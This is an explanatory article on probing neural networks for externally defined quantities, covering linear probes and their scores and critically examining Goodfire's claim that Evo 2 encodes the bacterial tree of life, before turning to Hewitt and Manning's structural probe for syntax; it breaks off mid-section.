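# Probing neural networks for externally defined structure

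## What a probe is and what it reads

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries internally. A researcher picks a measurable quantity, takes its values from a source outside the network, and fits a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts those values from the numbers the network computes while processing an input. If the probe predicts well on cases that weren't used to fit it, the quantity is *decodable* from the network. Researchers are often interested in quantities that the network was not given as labels during training, such as the latitude of a city in a model of text, or how closely two bacteria are related in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences.

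### Activations and embeddings

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. It helps to treat them as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in a large model.

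A transformer, the design behind most language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, letters of DNA) as input, and each layer computes one vector per token. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. At layer 0, this is the token's starting vector, before any other token has influenced it. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers can take the vector at the last token or average the vectors of all tokens. A vector that represents an item, such as a word, a species or a cell, is an embedding.

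### Why prediction can reward a network for tracking hidden quantities

Foundation models, the large networks used as a base for many tasks, learn mostly by prediction. The training program hides a piece of the data, usually the next token, compares the network's guess with the real token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Nobody labels the topic, mood or setting of a text, but these affect what comes next. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words has no information about the bar, so "three course menu" becomes a plausible continuation.

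Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, make this intuition exact. Their simplest example is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts over. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle, and a predictor sees only the digits. The best the predictor can do is to hold a probability for each state and revise all three after every digit:

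$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of probabilities, $T^{(x)}$ lists the chance of each move between states while the source emits digit $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. If each state starts with probability one third and the first digit is a 1, the odds are two to one that it came from the slot that always emits 1, because the random slot emits 1 only half the time. If the next digit is also a 1, it must have come from the random slot, so the digit after it must be 0. Predicting well requires following the cycle, even though the cycle does not appear in any label.

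It can require more than predicting the next digit does. After 01, the next digit is the random one. After 10, the source is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history, but the chance that the digit after it is a 1 is zero after 01 and three quarters after 10.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two richer sources to see whether real networks keep such distinctions, then fitted a linear map from activations to the correct probabilities. For one source, whose possible probability vectors form a fractal when plotted, the map recovered the fractal from activations of 64 numbers, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre. The other source has 36 belief states, many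 of which give the same probabilities for the next token. For this source, distances between activations matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

These are small networks and artificial sources with a known mechanism. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to hidden processes made of several parts, again with a generator that the researchers specify. Text and genomes have no such specified generator, and a network of limited size may learn shortcuts that predict nearly as well. So the theory gives a reason to look for a hidden quantity but doesn't guarantee finding one. Researchers do sometimes find one in networks trained on natural data. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), for example, describes a language model that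 learned, without labels, a single unit whose activation differs between positive and negative text.

### The linear probe

Most quantities do not sit in one unit, so a probe combines all of them. For a target that is a number, the linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations $a$ plus a constant, $\hat y = w^\top a + b$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

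The sum measures the error on the fitting examples. The last term penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the activations, after subtracting their mean, and $y$ holds the target values treated the same way, the solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The penalty matters because activation vectors have many dimensions and labelled examples are few. When there are more dimensions than examples, an unpenalised probe can usually fit any labels, even meaningless ones.

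A two-dimensional example is enough to show this. Suppose a network produces two activations for each of seven imaginary towns. We fit the probe on towns A to D and test it on towns E to G.

| Town | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | True latitude | Reading, $\lambda=0$ | Reading, $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 62 | 63 | 51.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 50 | 49 | 44.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 32 | 31 | 35.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 16 | 17 | 28.5 |
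| E | 0.5 | 1 | 51 | 55 | 47.5 |
| F | 0 | −1 | 39 | 33 | 36.5 |
| G | −1 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 32 |

The four towns used for fitting have a mean latitude of 40, and $X^\top X$ is $4I$. Subtracting 40 from each latitude gives $X^\top y = (64, 28)$. Without a penalty, the weights are therefore $(16, 7)$ and the probe is $40 + 16a_1 + 7a_2$. Setting $\lambda = 4$ doubles the divisor from 4 to 8, which halves the weights.

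The usual score for such a probe is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

the share of the target's variation that the readings account for. A value of 1 means perfect readings, 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time, and a negative value means worse than that. On its own fitting towns the unpenalised probe scores 0.997. On the held-out towns it scores 0.60, because it exaggerates the differences between them. The penalised probe does worse on the fitting towns (0.75) and better on the held-out ones (0.90), which is the score that counts.

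For both probes, Pearson's correlation $r$ between the readings and the true values is 0.99 on the held-out towns. It measures how closely the two fall on a straight line and ignores errors of scale and offset. A probe with a high correlation but a mediocre R² therefore captures the pattern but has the wrong scale or offset. Studies report one measure or the other, and the two are not interchangeable.

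When the target is a class, such as north or south of latitude 40, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top a + b)})$, and fitting chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With more than two classes, the softmax function gives the probabilities. Besides accuracy, the common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. Among the held-out towns, only E lies north of 40, and its reading is higher than those of F and G, so the AUC is 1. If F's reading had been higher than E's, the AUC would have been 0.5.

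### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were decoding brain recordings this way well before anyone probed a language model. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into voxels, and according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex covers about 40,000 neurons that prefer different orientations. Researchers had assumed that voxels were too coarse to reveal the orientation of a striped pattern that a person was viewing. Kamitani and Tong noticed that individual voxels respond slightly more to some orientations than to others, and a linear classifier that combined these small differences could identify the orientation on the screen. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers treat each voxel as one dimension, fit a linear boundary on some of the trials, and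 test it on the rest.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea in language research to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of a vision network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The probes did not alter the network, and they mostly predicted the same classes that the network had learned from labels. Alain and Bengio mention, as a possible further step, probing for something the network was given no labels for.

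Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema took that step with arithmetic in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017). They trained small recurrent networks to read bracketed sums one symbol at a time and give the answer, then tested whether the best network solved each bracket separately and combined the results or kept a running total. The two strategies produce different intermediate values. After the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), for example, the bracket-by-bracket method holds −1, while the running total is 6. A linear "diagnostic classifier" fitted to the network's activations tracked the running total with a correlation of 0.95 on expressions of nine numbers, compared with 0.52 for the bracket results.

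### Four claims behind one score

Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy indicates that the network computes the information in question. Others drew weaker conclusions from the same kind of score, and Belinkov notes that terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" often went undefined. Suppose a probe predicts latitude from a language model's activations with a high R² on held-out cities. Someone might draw any of four conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that latitude is decodable, that the model made latitude easier to decode than it was in the input, that the model computes latitude as a variable, or that the model uses latitude to produce its output.

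The score directly measures decodability, which is always relative to a kind of readout. A more flexible probe may succeed where a linear one fails, though *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the concern that a large probe learns the task itself. A low score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Ritchie and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which single neurons clearly distinguish one face from another, while a decoder applied to fMRI data from the same region could not.

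A probe may decode something other than the property it was meant to detect. Braun discusses an attempt to detect whether a text had been in a model's training data. The probe reached an AUC of 69.8, where 50 is chance, but the texts inside and outside the training data came from different dates, and another group had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could also separate them. On models deliberately trained on test items, with comparison texts drawn from the same dataset, the probe's AUC was only 54.0 and 51.9.

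To show that a network made a target *easier* to decode, we have to run the same readout on the input and compare the results. If a layer's activations $Z$ depend on the target $X$ only through the input $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, so the layer can't contain more information about the target than the input does. For example, the word "Oslo" already determines Oslo's latitude, but a network's trained weights can put that information in a format that a weighted sum can decode. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed. But they also found that the *untrained* layers of a small digit-reading network cut the error from 8% to 2%, so an improvement over the input doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything about the target.

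The claim that the network *computes* the target as a variable is stronger still. A model of text might represent a city's country, language and climate, and a weighted sum of those could predict latitude well even if nothing inside the model corresponds to latitude. Testing rival hypotheses against each other helps, which is why the arithmetic study is more persuasive than a single correlation of 0.95 would be. Even in that study, the running-total hypothesis fit well for expressions that nest to the left but badly for those that nest to the right, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates it.

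A probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe decodes, though this is the claim people most often want to make. Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it" the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is false because a classifier will exploit any difference in the data, whether or not the brain does. In one study they cite, a classifier decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they note that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes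 as predicted.

The method has five steps. Researchers first choose a measurable target. They then find a reference, a source outside the model for the target's true or best-known values. Next, they fit a readout, such as a linear probe, and score it on held-out cases. They run controls, including control tasks with arbitrary labels, to rule out chance and simpler explanations. Finally, if they claim that the model uses the information they read out, they intervene on the model to test that claim.

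## A worked case: the bacterial tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2 takes in DNA one base at a time (A, C, G or T) and predicts the next base. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained it on 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Identifying the species a sequence comes from should help the model predict the next base, because species differ in how often each base and combination of bases occurs.

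*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* tests the stronger idea that Evo 2's activations also reflect how closely two species are related. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, published the study on its website in August 2025 as a research update, without peer review.

The target was phylogenetic distance, the total length of the branches that connect two species on an evolutionary tree. If two species lie 0.4 and 0.7 units from their last common ancestor, the distance between them is 1.1. Goodfire took these distances for more than 2,400 bacterial species from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), whose branch lengths reflect differences in 120 marker genes.

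### One vector per species

Related bacteria have similar genes, which creates a confound. If researchers gave Evo 2 the same gene from two close relatives, the inputs would be almost identical, and so would the activations, even if the network did not represent species at all. To avoid this, Goodfire sampled regions at random and independently for each species, so regions from different bacteria would usually contain different genes.

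Each region was 4,000 bases long, and together the regions covered about 5% of a genome. That would be between 11 and 81 regions for genomes of 0.9 to 6.5 million bases, the range in a set of 30 bacterial genomes that *CAKR* (2025) uses for a different purpose. Even if two species had the same genes in the same order, only about 5% of the DNA sampled from one would have its counterpart in the sample from the other.

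Goodfire ran every region through Evo 2 and recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxonomic groups had scored best. They ignored the first 2,000 positions of each region, where the network has little context, and averaged the activations over the last 2,000. They then averaged over all the regions of each species to get one embedding per species. Goodfire does not state which size of Evo 2 it used. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the study, infers from the number of layers that Goodfire used the version with 7 billion parameters, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions.

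Activations vary a lot within a genome, for example between a gene and the DNA next to it, but averaging cancels out most of that variation. The results that follow therefore mainly reflect properties that stay roughly constant across a genome and differ between species.

### Reading distances from the embeddings

Goodfire first plotted the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep near neighbours together. The plots showed branching shapes, with species grouped by taxonomic class and, where there were enough species, by order and family. Structure seen in such a plot still needs to be measured.

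The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them. It mostly fell as phylogenetic distance grew, but not linearly. Goodfire then tried geodesic distance, following earlier work on language models. They linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected all the species, and added up the angles along the shortest chain of links between each pair. These distances rose roughly in proportion to phylogenetic distance over most of the range. Goodfire describes the species as lying on a *manifold*, a curved surface within the larger space, where distances along the surface track phylogenetic distance.

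The trend broke down at the largest phylogenetic distances. Almost all of those pairs included a member of the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls, highly reduced genomes and ambiguous stop codons. Goodfire suggests that the neighbour graph may not capture this outlying group well, which is plausible because every path to an isolated group must pass through the same few links. But reduced genomes and an unusual use of codons (the three-base units that code for amino acids) would also change the statistics of the DNA, so these species' embeddings may be unusual for reasons other than how long ago they diverged.

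Next, Goodfire looked for a flat version of the same structure. They fitted a linear map from the full embedding to a few coordinates, aiming to make the angles between species match their phylogenetic distances while preserving much of the original embedding. With ten coordinates, the correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.98, and adding more coordinates improved it little.

A correlation of 0.98 on the species used for fitting would mean little by itself, because there were more dimensions than species (assuming the model was the 7-billion-parameter version). But Goodfire reports that species held out at random scored about as well, so the map generalized to new species. However, a species held out at random usually has close relatives among the fitting species, and the map can score well just by placing it near them.

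Goodfire therefore also held out whole clades, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Each run left out about 20 clades, each containing about 1% of the species, for a total of 20%. The correlation on these clades was about 0.9. At that correlation, a straight-line fit leaves 19% of the variation in distances unexplained, compared with 4% at 0.98. Goodfire guesses that the correlation is lower because each clade has its own direction in the embedding space, which the map can't be trained to ignore without data from that clade. Penalising large weights made the held-out results worse.

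I'd treat 0.9 as the study's main result, since it is the only one of these scores that measures how well the map places unfamiliar branches of the tree.

The ten coordinates also account for about 70% of the variance in the embeddings after averaging by species. Averaging had already removed most of the variation within genomes, so much of what remained was bound to be variation between species. The 70% shows that the map relies on large differences between the embeddings, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's activity on an ordinary stretch of DNA is related to ancestry.

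### An attempt to reproduce the result

In October 2025, two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce the study in four and a half days with one graphics processor. They posted the results about five months later, also without peer review, and warned that they might have forgotten some details. They used 2,458 species, layer 24 and the same 27 neighbours. They also made sure that the inputs contained none of the taxonomic tags found in part of Evo 2's training data.

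| Comparison with phylogenetic distance | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80* | 0.105 |
| Geodesic distance (Pearson correlation) | 0.78* | 0.379 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace, fitting species (Pearson correlation) | 0.98 | 0.504 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace, held-out clades | about 0.9 | not tested |

*The authors of the reproduction give these two values for Goodfire. They do not appear in the text of Goodfire's post.

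The authors concluded that they had broadly reproduced the finding. Distances did rise together, and some classes, such as the Alphaproteobacteria, separated clearly in the learned subspace. But a rank correlation of 0.105 is close to zero, and the geodesic plot showed a broad, mushroom-shaped cloud, whereas Goodfire's showed a clear trend.

They offered several explanations. Their species came from three chunks of a public dataset, so they may have had too many species from some lineages and too few from others, while Goodfire may have picked species more evenly across the tree. Uneven coverage would also weaken the neighbour graph where species are sparse, and an earlier run with fewer species had looked a little cleaner. They also had to guess details that Goodfire's post leaves out, such as how many passes over the data the fitting took.

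They also explain the gap by saying that Goodfire's 0.98 came from held-out clades while their own 0.504 came from the species used for fitting, so the two aren't comparable. This is mistaken, because Goodfire's post gives 0.98 for the fitting species and about 0.9 for the held-out clades. Both scores therefore come from fitting species, and the gap between them is real. Even if the 0.98 had come from held-out clades, that wouldn't explain why it was higher, because scores are normally lower on held-out data than on fitting data.

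The authors don't discuss two further possibilities. The first is noise in the embeddings. They report five regions per genome and 5% coverage, but five regions of 4,000 bases total 20,000 bases, which is 5% of only 400,000. Most bacterial genomes are several times longer, so either the coverage was well below 5% or the sampled sequences were fragments of genomes. For a genome of 4 million bases, Goodfire's 5% would mean 50 regions. Averaging over a tenth as many regions makes the random error about three times larger, which would hurt all three comparisons.

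The second possibility concerns only the subspace. Their map also had more dimensions than there were species to fit, so even noisy embeddings should have allowed a good fit to those species. A score of 0.504 suggests that the fitting procedure stopped well short of the best map, although they report that it converged. The score is little evidence of what the embeddings contain. The cosine and geodesic results are more worrying because they involve no fitting. The exact strength of the relationship remains uncertain until someone repeats the work with Goodfire's own species list and settings.

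### What counting bases could explain

In an online discussion of the result, critics argued that even if the 0.98 and the 0.9 are both right, they don't show that Evo 2 represents evolutionary relationships. Suppose evolution only changed single bases, and we naively encoded each genome with one coordinate per position, whose value is the base found there. Species that diverged longer ago would differ at more positions, so we could read phylogenetic distances off this encoding even though nothing in it represents a tree.

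Sampling different regions from each species stops this encoding from working, because the positions no longer correspond. Genome-wide properties remain, such as GC content (the share of bases that are G or C) and the frequency of each *k-mer* (a word of $k$ bases, such as TTCA). Related species tend to have similar values of both.

We can see exactly what averaging preserves by considering a very limited network. Suppose its activations at each position are some function $g$ of the last four bases and nothing else. Averaging over $L$ positions gives

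$$\bar e = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} g(x_{t-3},x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t) = \sum_{m} f_m\, g(m),$$

where $m$ runs over the 256 possible four-base words and $f_m$ is the frequency of each word in the sample. The embedding is just a weighted sum of 256 frequencies. This network can't work out what species it is processing, since it never has more than four bases to go on, but its species averages would still differ between species and be similar for relatives.

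A few dozen randomly sampled regions are enough to estimate statistics such as GC content well. For example, averaging over 2,000 bases in each of 50 regions covers 100,000 bases. If the bases were independent, the estimate for a genome with a GC content of 65% would typically be off by about 0.15 percentage points. The real error is larger because neighbouring bases aren't independent, but the estimate is still good.

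How much information about ancestry these statistics contain depends on the length of the words. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) describes a tree-building network that initially averaged over more than 1,000 positions. If each position encodes only its own base, the average is the base composition, which was nearly the same for every species in the tree. Training worked only after the researchers replaced the average with a measure of similarity between sequences. Longer words carry more information, and biologists have long used the frequencies of four-base words to tell species apart. According to *DNABERT-S*, this method is simple and effective but limited by its reliance on those frequencies alone.

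Goodfire's own post contains the most direct evidence for this explanation. Goodfire used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict each species' position in the learned subspace from genome-wide statistics for combinations of up to four bases (at most 340 numbers), with a correlation of about 0.9. The main direction of variation in the subspace also correlated with the frequencies of certain codons. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that Evo 2 picks up a species' "style" of DNA from context, much as a language model can pick up an author's style from a few pages. The critics pointed out that the finding undercuts an earlier part of the post, where independent sampling was supposed to have dealt with similarity between sequences.

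I think the critics are right about this, but the result doesn't settle how much Evo 2 adds. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be sampling noise, because the embeddings came from 5% of each genome and the statistics from all of it, and some may be information that short words don't contain. Goodfire mentions that Evo 2 may have memorised longer sequences unique to a species or group, which is how some existing software identifies bacteria. The informative experiment, which Goodfire does not report, would be to fit the same kind of ten-dimensional map directly to the 340 statistics and test it on the same held-out clades. If that map also reached 0.9, there would be no reason to think Evo 2 makes relatedness easier to decode than counting short words does.

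Similar comparisons on other tasks have had mixed results. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026), a technical report on a model called GenomeOcean, scores how well clusters of DNA fragments from ten microbial species match the species, with 1 as a perfect match. Four-base frequencies scored 0.79. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, did worse at 0.68, and GenomeOcean did slightly better at 0.86. An untrained copy of GenomeOcean scored 0.31. On a harder problem, separating the main genomes of fungal mitochondria from small extra pieces of mitochondrial DNA, the frequencies failed and GenomeOcean's embeddings cut the errors between the two classes sevenfold. Trained networks can evidently encode information beyond four-base frequencies, but clustering ten well-separated species is not a good test of whether they encode more about ancestry.

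Some evidence also suggests that simple statistics are a poor measure of relatedness between distant genomes. In tests on viral genomes, *Protein Set Transformer* reports that k-mer vectors and the embeddings of HyenaDNA, another DNA model, correlated positively with relatedness only among closely related genomes. If the same were true of bacteria, frequencies alone would be unlikely to produce the steady trend that Goodfire found over most of the tree. However, viral genomes are much shorter, so the result may not apply to bacteria.

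### Does a compact surface imply use?

One reply to the critics was that the geometry is the discovery. On this view, if relatedness forms a compact surface that researchers can detect, that is evidence that the network uses relatedness, whatever statistics it derives from. The critics thought this was only weak evidence, because they would expect such a surface even if the network didn't use it. They compared the case to fitting a probe to the memory of a computer running a video game. The probe could probably tell whether the player was tired, since tired people play differently, although no part of the game's program computes tiredness.

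They also argued that a small number of dimensions isn't surprising. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, if distances between points in a large space carry some information, distances in a random subspace of much lower dimension will carry most of it too. This is correct in general, but ten dimensions is rather few. A random projection to ten dimensions typically changes the distance between two points by about 22%, so a random subspace probably wouldn't reach 0.98. However, Goodfire fitted its subspace to the phylogenetic distances rather than choosing it at random. Its accuracy therefore shows that ten dimensions *can* hold the distances, but not that those dimensions are reserved for them in the network.

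Goodfire writes that Evo 2 "may" infer the species from context and that this helps to orient its predictions. Some retellings are less cautious. To test the claim, researchers could move the activations for one species towards those of another and check whether the predicted bases also shift towards those of the second species. Goodfire mentions studying how the network builds and uses these representations as future work.

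### Distances are not a tree

Another objection concerned the target. Biologists use a phylogeny mainly for its branching order (which species share a more recent ancestor) and its branch lengths. A correlation between distances is weak evidence about the branching order, as an example with five imaginary species shows.

| Pairs | True distance | Distance read from the network |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 2.0 | 2.1 |
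| A–C and B–D | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| A–D and B–C | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| E and each of the others | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The correlation between the two columns over all ten pairs is 0.999. But the true distances group A with B and C with D, while the network's distances group A with C and B with D. The correlation is high because E is far from everything else in both columns, and the small differences that determine the branching order hardly affect the correlation.

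A fairer test would build a tree from the network's distances and compare it with the reference tree. The usual score is the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance. Cutting any inner branch of a tree divides the species into two groups, and the score is the share of such divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. It is 0 if the trees have the same branching order and 1 if they share no divisions. In the example, the score is 1 even though the correlation is 0.999.

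Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several sequence models, including Evo 2, in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, a peer-reviewed paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They computed an embedding for each protein sequence, measured the straight-line distances between embeddings, and built trees from those distances with the standard neighbour-joining algorithm. The reference trees came from TreeBase, a collection of trees from published studies, and TreeFam, a database of animal gene families.

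| Method | TreeBase (1,533 trees) | TreeFam (9,586 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment and tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| PHYLA, a network trained on evolutionary distances | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM2, a protein model with 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Lower scores are better. Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two sequences differ, is about the simplest comparison possible, and it beat Evo 2 on both collections. Evo 2 ranked near the bottom on TreeBase and last on TreeFam. No method recovers the TreeBase trees well, since even the standard software scored only 0.65 there.

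Ektefaie and colleagues also clustered bacteria from GTDB, the database that Goodfire used. They averaged embeddings over 120 marker proteins for each organism and checked whether the clusters matched taxonomic groups. On a scale where 1 means no cluster mixes groups, Evo 2's average score over five samples ranged from 0.58 for classes to 0.82 for species, compared with 0.69 and 0.98 for PHYLA. The main results, which use one sample, list Evo 2's scores as 0.50 for classes and 0.64 for species. Evo 2's two species scores are hard to reconcile, since the standard deviation over the five samples was only 0.03. In both sets of results, Evo 2's embeddings contain some taxonomic information but less than PHYLA's.

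This is evidence against a strong reading of Goodfire's result, but it doesn't contradict the result. Evo 2 is a model of DNA and the benchmark consists of proteins, and Ektefaie and colleagues do not explain how they converted one into the other. They also used raw distances, while Goodfire's best results came from a map fitted to the tree. Fitting might not have helped, though. When Ektefaie and colleagues trained small additional networks on ESM2's frozen embeddings, the best scored 0.77 on TreeBase, hardly better than the raw distances, and 0.79 on TreeFam, which was worse than the raw distances. They did not try this with Evo 2.

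The amount of sequence may matter most. The proteins in TreeBase average 322 amino acids, or fewer than 1,000 bases, while Goodfire averaged embeddings over tens of thousands of bases from across a genome. If Goodfire's embeddings mostly reflect genome-wide statistics, we should expect good distances from long samples and poor trees from single genes. Other explanations could also account for this pattern, including a mismatch between a DNA model and protein data.

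A direct test would be to build one tree of the held-out clades from Goodfire's own embeddings and another from the 340 base statistics, then score both against GTDB. As of October 2026, no peer-reviewed study appears to have run this test or any other test of Goodfire's result.

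## Naming a target that can be measured

A probe needs a target whose value can be written down for a given sentence. "Understanding grammar" has no such value, so researchers who want to know whether a model understands grammar have to replace it with a quantity that has one.

Linguists can draw the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" as a tree in which every word except the root hangs from the word it depends on. In this tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four links from "store", even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food". John Hewitt uses this example in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* to explain why a model trained on text might track the tree. A sensible next sentence has to treat the chef, not the store, as out of food.

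The same tree provides several types of target. A word's part of speech is a class, and its depth, the number of links between it and the root, is a number. The number of links between two words is a pairwise distance, and the full set of links is a tree. A researcher who knows how the data is generated can also use the hidden state of that process as a target.

| Type of target | Example | Success | Failure |
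|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Is this square of the board empty, black or white? | Accuracy on new cases well above always guessing the commonest class | No better than that guess |
| Number | Latitude of a city | High R² on new cases | R² near zero, or readings in the right order but on the wrong scale |
| Pairwise distance | Links between two words | Readings rise with the true distance among near pairs as well as far ones | A correlation that comes from a few distant pairs |
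| Tree | Which words are directly linked | A tree built from the readings contains most of the true links | The rebuilt tree is no better than a trivial one |
| Hidden state | Probability of each state, given the symbols so far | Readings match the correct probabilities, even where two histories predict the same next symbol | Readings differ only where the next-symbol predictions differ |

The type of target can change the conclusion. For the five imaginary species in the previous section, the distances correlated at 0.999, but the branching order was wrong. Success on any of these targets answers only what Hewitt calls a proxy question, whether this particular probe can extract the quantity.

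### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, chose pairwise distance as their target. Their hypothesis was that a single linear map, the same for every sentence, would place the words so that the squared distance between any two of them equals the number of links between them in the tree. If $h_i$ is the model's vector for word $i$ and $B$ is the matrix to fit, the squared distance is

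$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 .$$

Fitting searches for the $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_{T^\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right| ,$$

where $d_{T^\ell}(w_i,w_j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree of sentence $\ell$. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s^\ell|^2$, the number of word pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. For the chef sentence, a perfect $B$ would put "chef" at squared distance 1 from "was" and "store" at squared distance 4.

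The trees came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences parsed by people. The vectors came from ELMo and BERT, two language models trained without parse trees. To score the probe on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance, and counted how many of the true links it contained. They fitted a second probe to each word's depth in the tree, using the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$. Depth gives each link a direction, because the deeper of two linked words depends on the shallower one.

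| Source of the readings | True links recovered | Distance correlation | Root identified | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain joining each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of those vectors over the sentence | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
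| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

Joining each word to the next recovers almost half of the links, and an untrained layer recovers about 60%, so training accounts for roughly 17 of ELMo's 77 points. The table contains no untrained BERT, so BERT's larger lead over these baselines combines the effects of training and a different design. Of the two BERT-large layers, layer 15 recovers more links, but layer 16 has the better distance correlation.

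Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in $B$, which sets how many dimensions the mapped vectors have. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, though the original vectors had 768 or 1,024.

They describe their target as an "extremely strict notion" of syntax because it requires every pair of words to be the right distance apart. A low score would have ruled out this geometry, but the model could still have encoded grammar in some other way. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a looser alternative, the perceptron probe. It calculates distance with the same formula, but it is trained to produce distances whose minimum spanning tree is correct, whatever their exact values.

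The strict target still omits the direction of a link and its grammatical type (subject, object and so on), so *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the target to labelled, directed trees. A single overall score also hides differences between types of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore reports the share of links recovered for each grammatical relation.

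### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance but did not explain why. PAIR, a research group at Google, later gave a geometric explanation. In a tree with a centre X and three leaves, A, B and C, each one link from X, any two leaves are two links apart.

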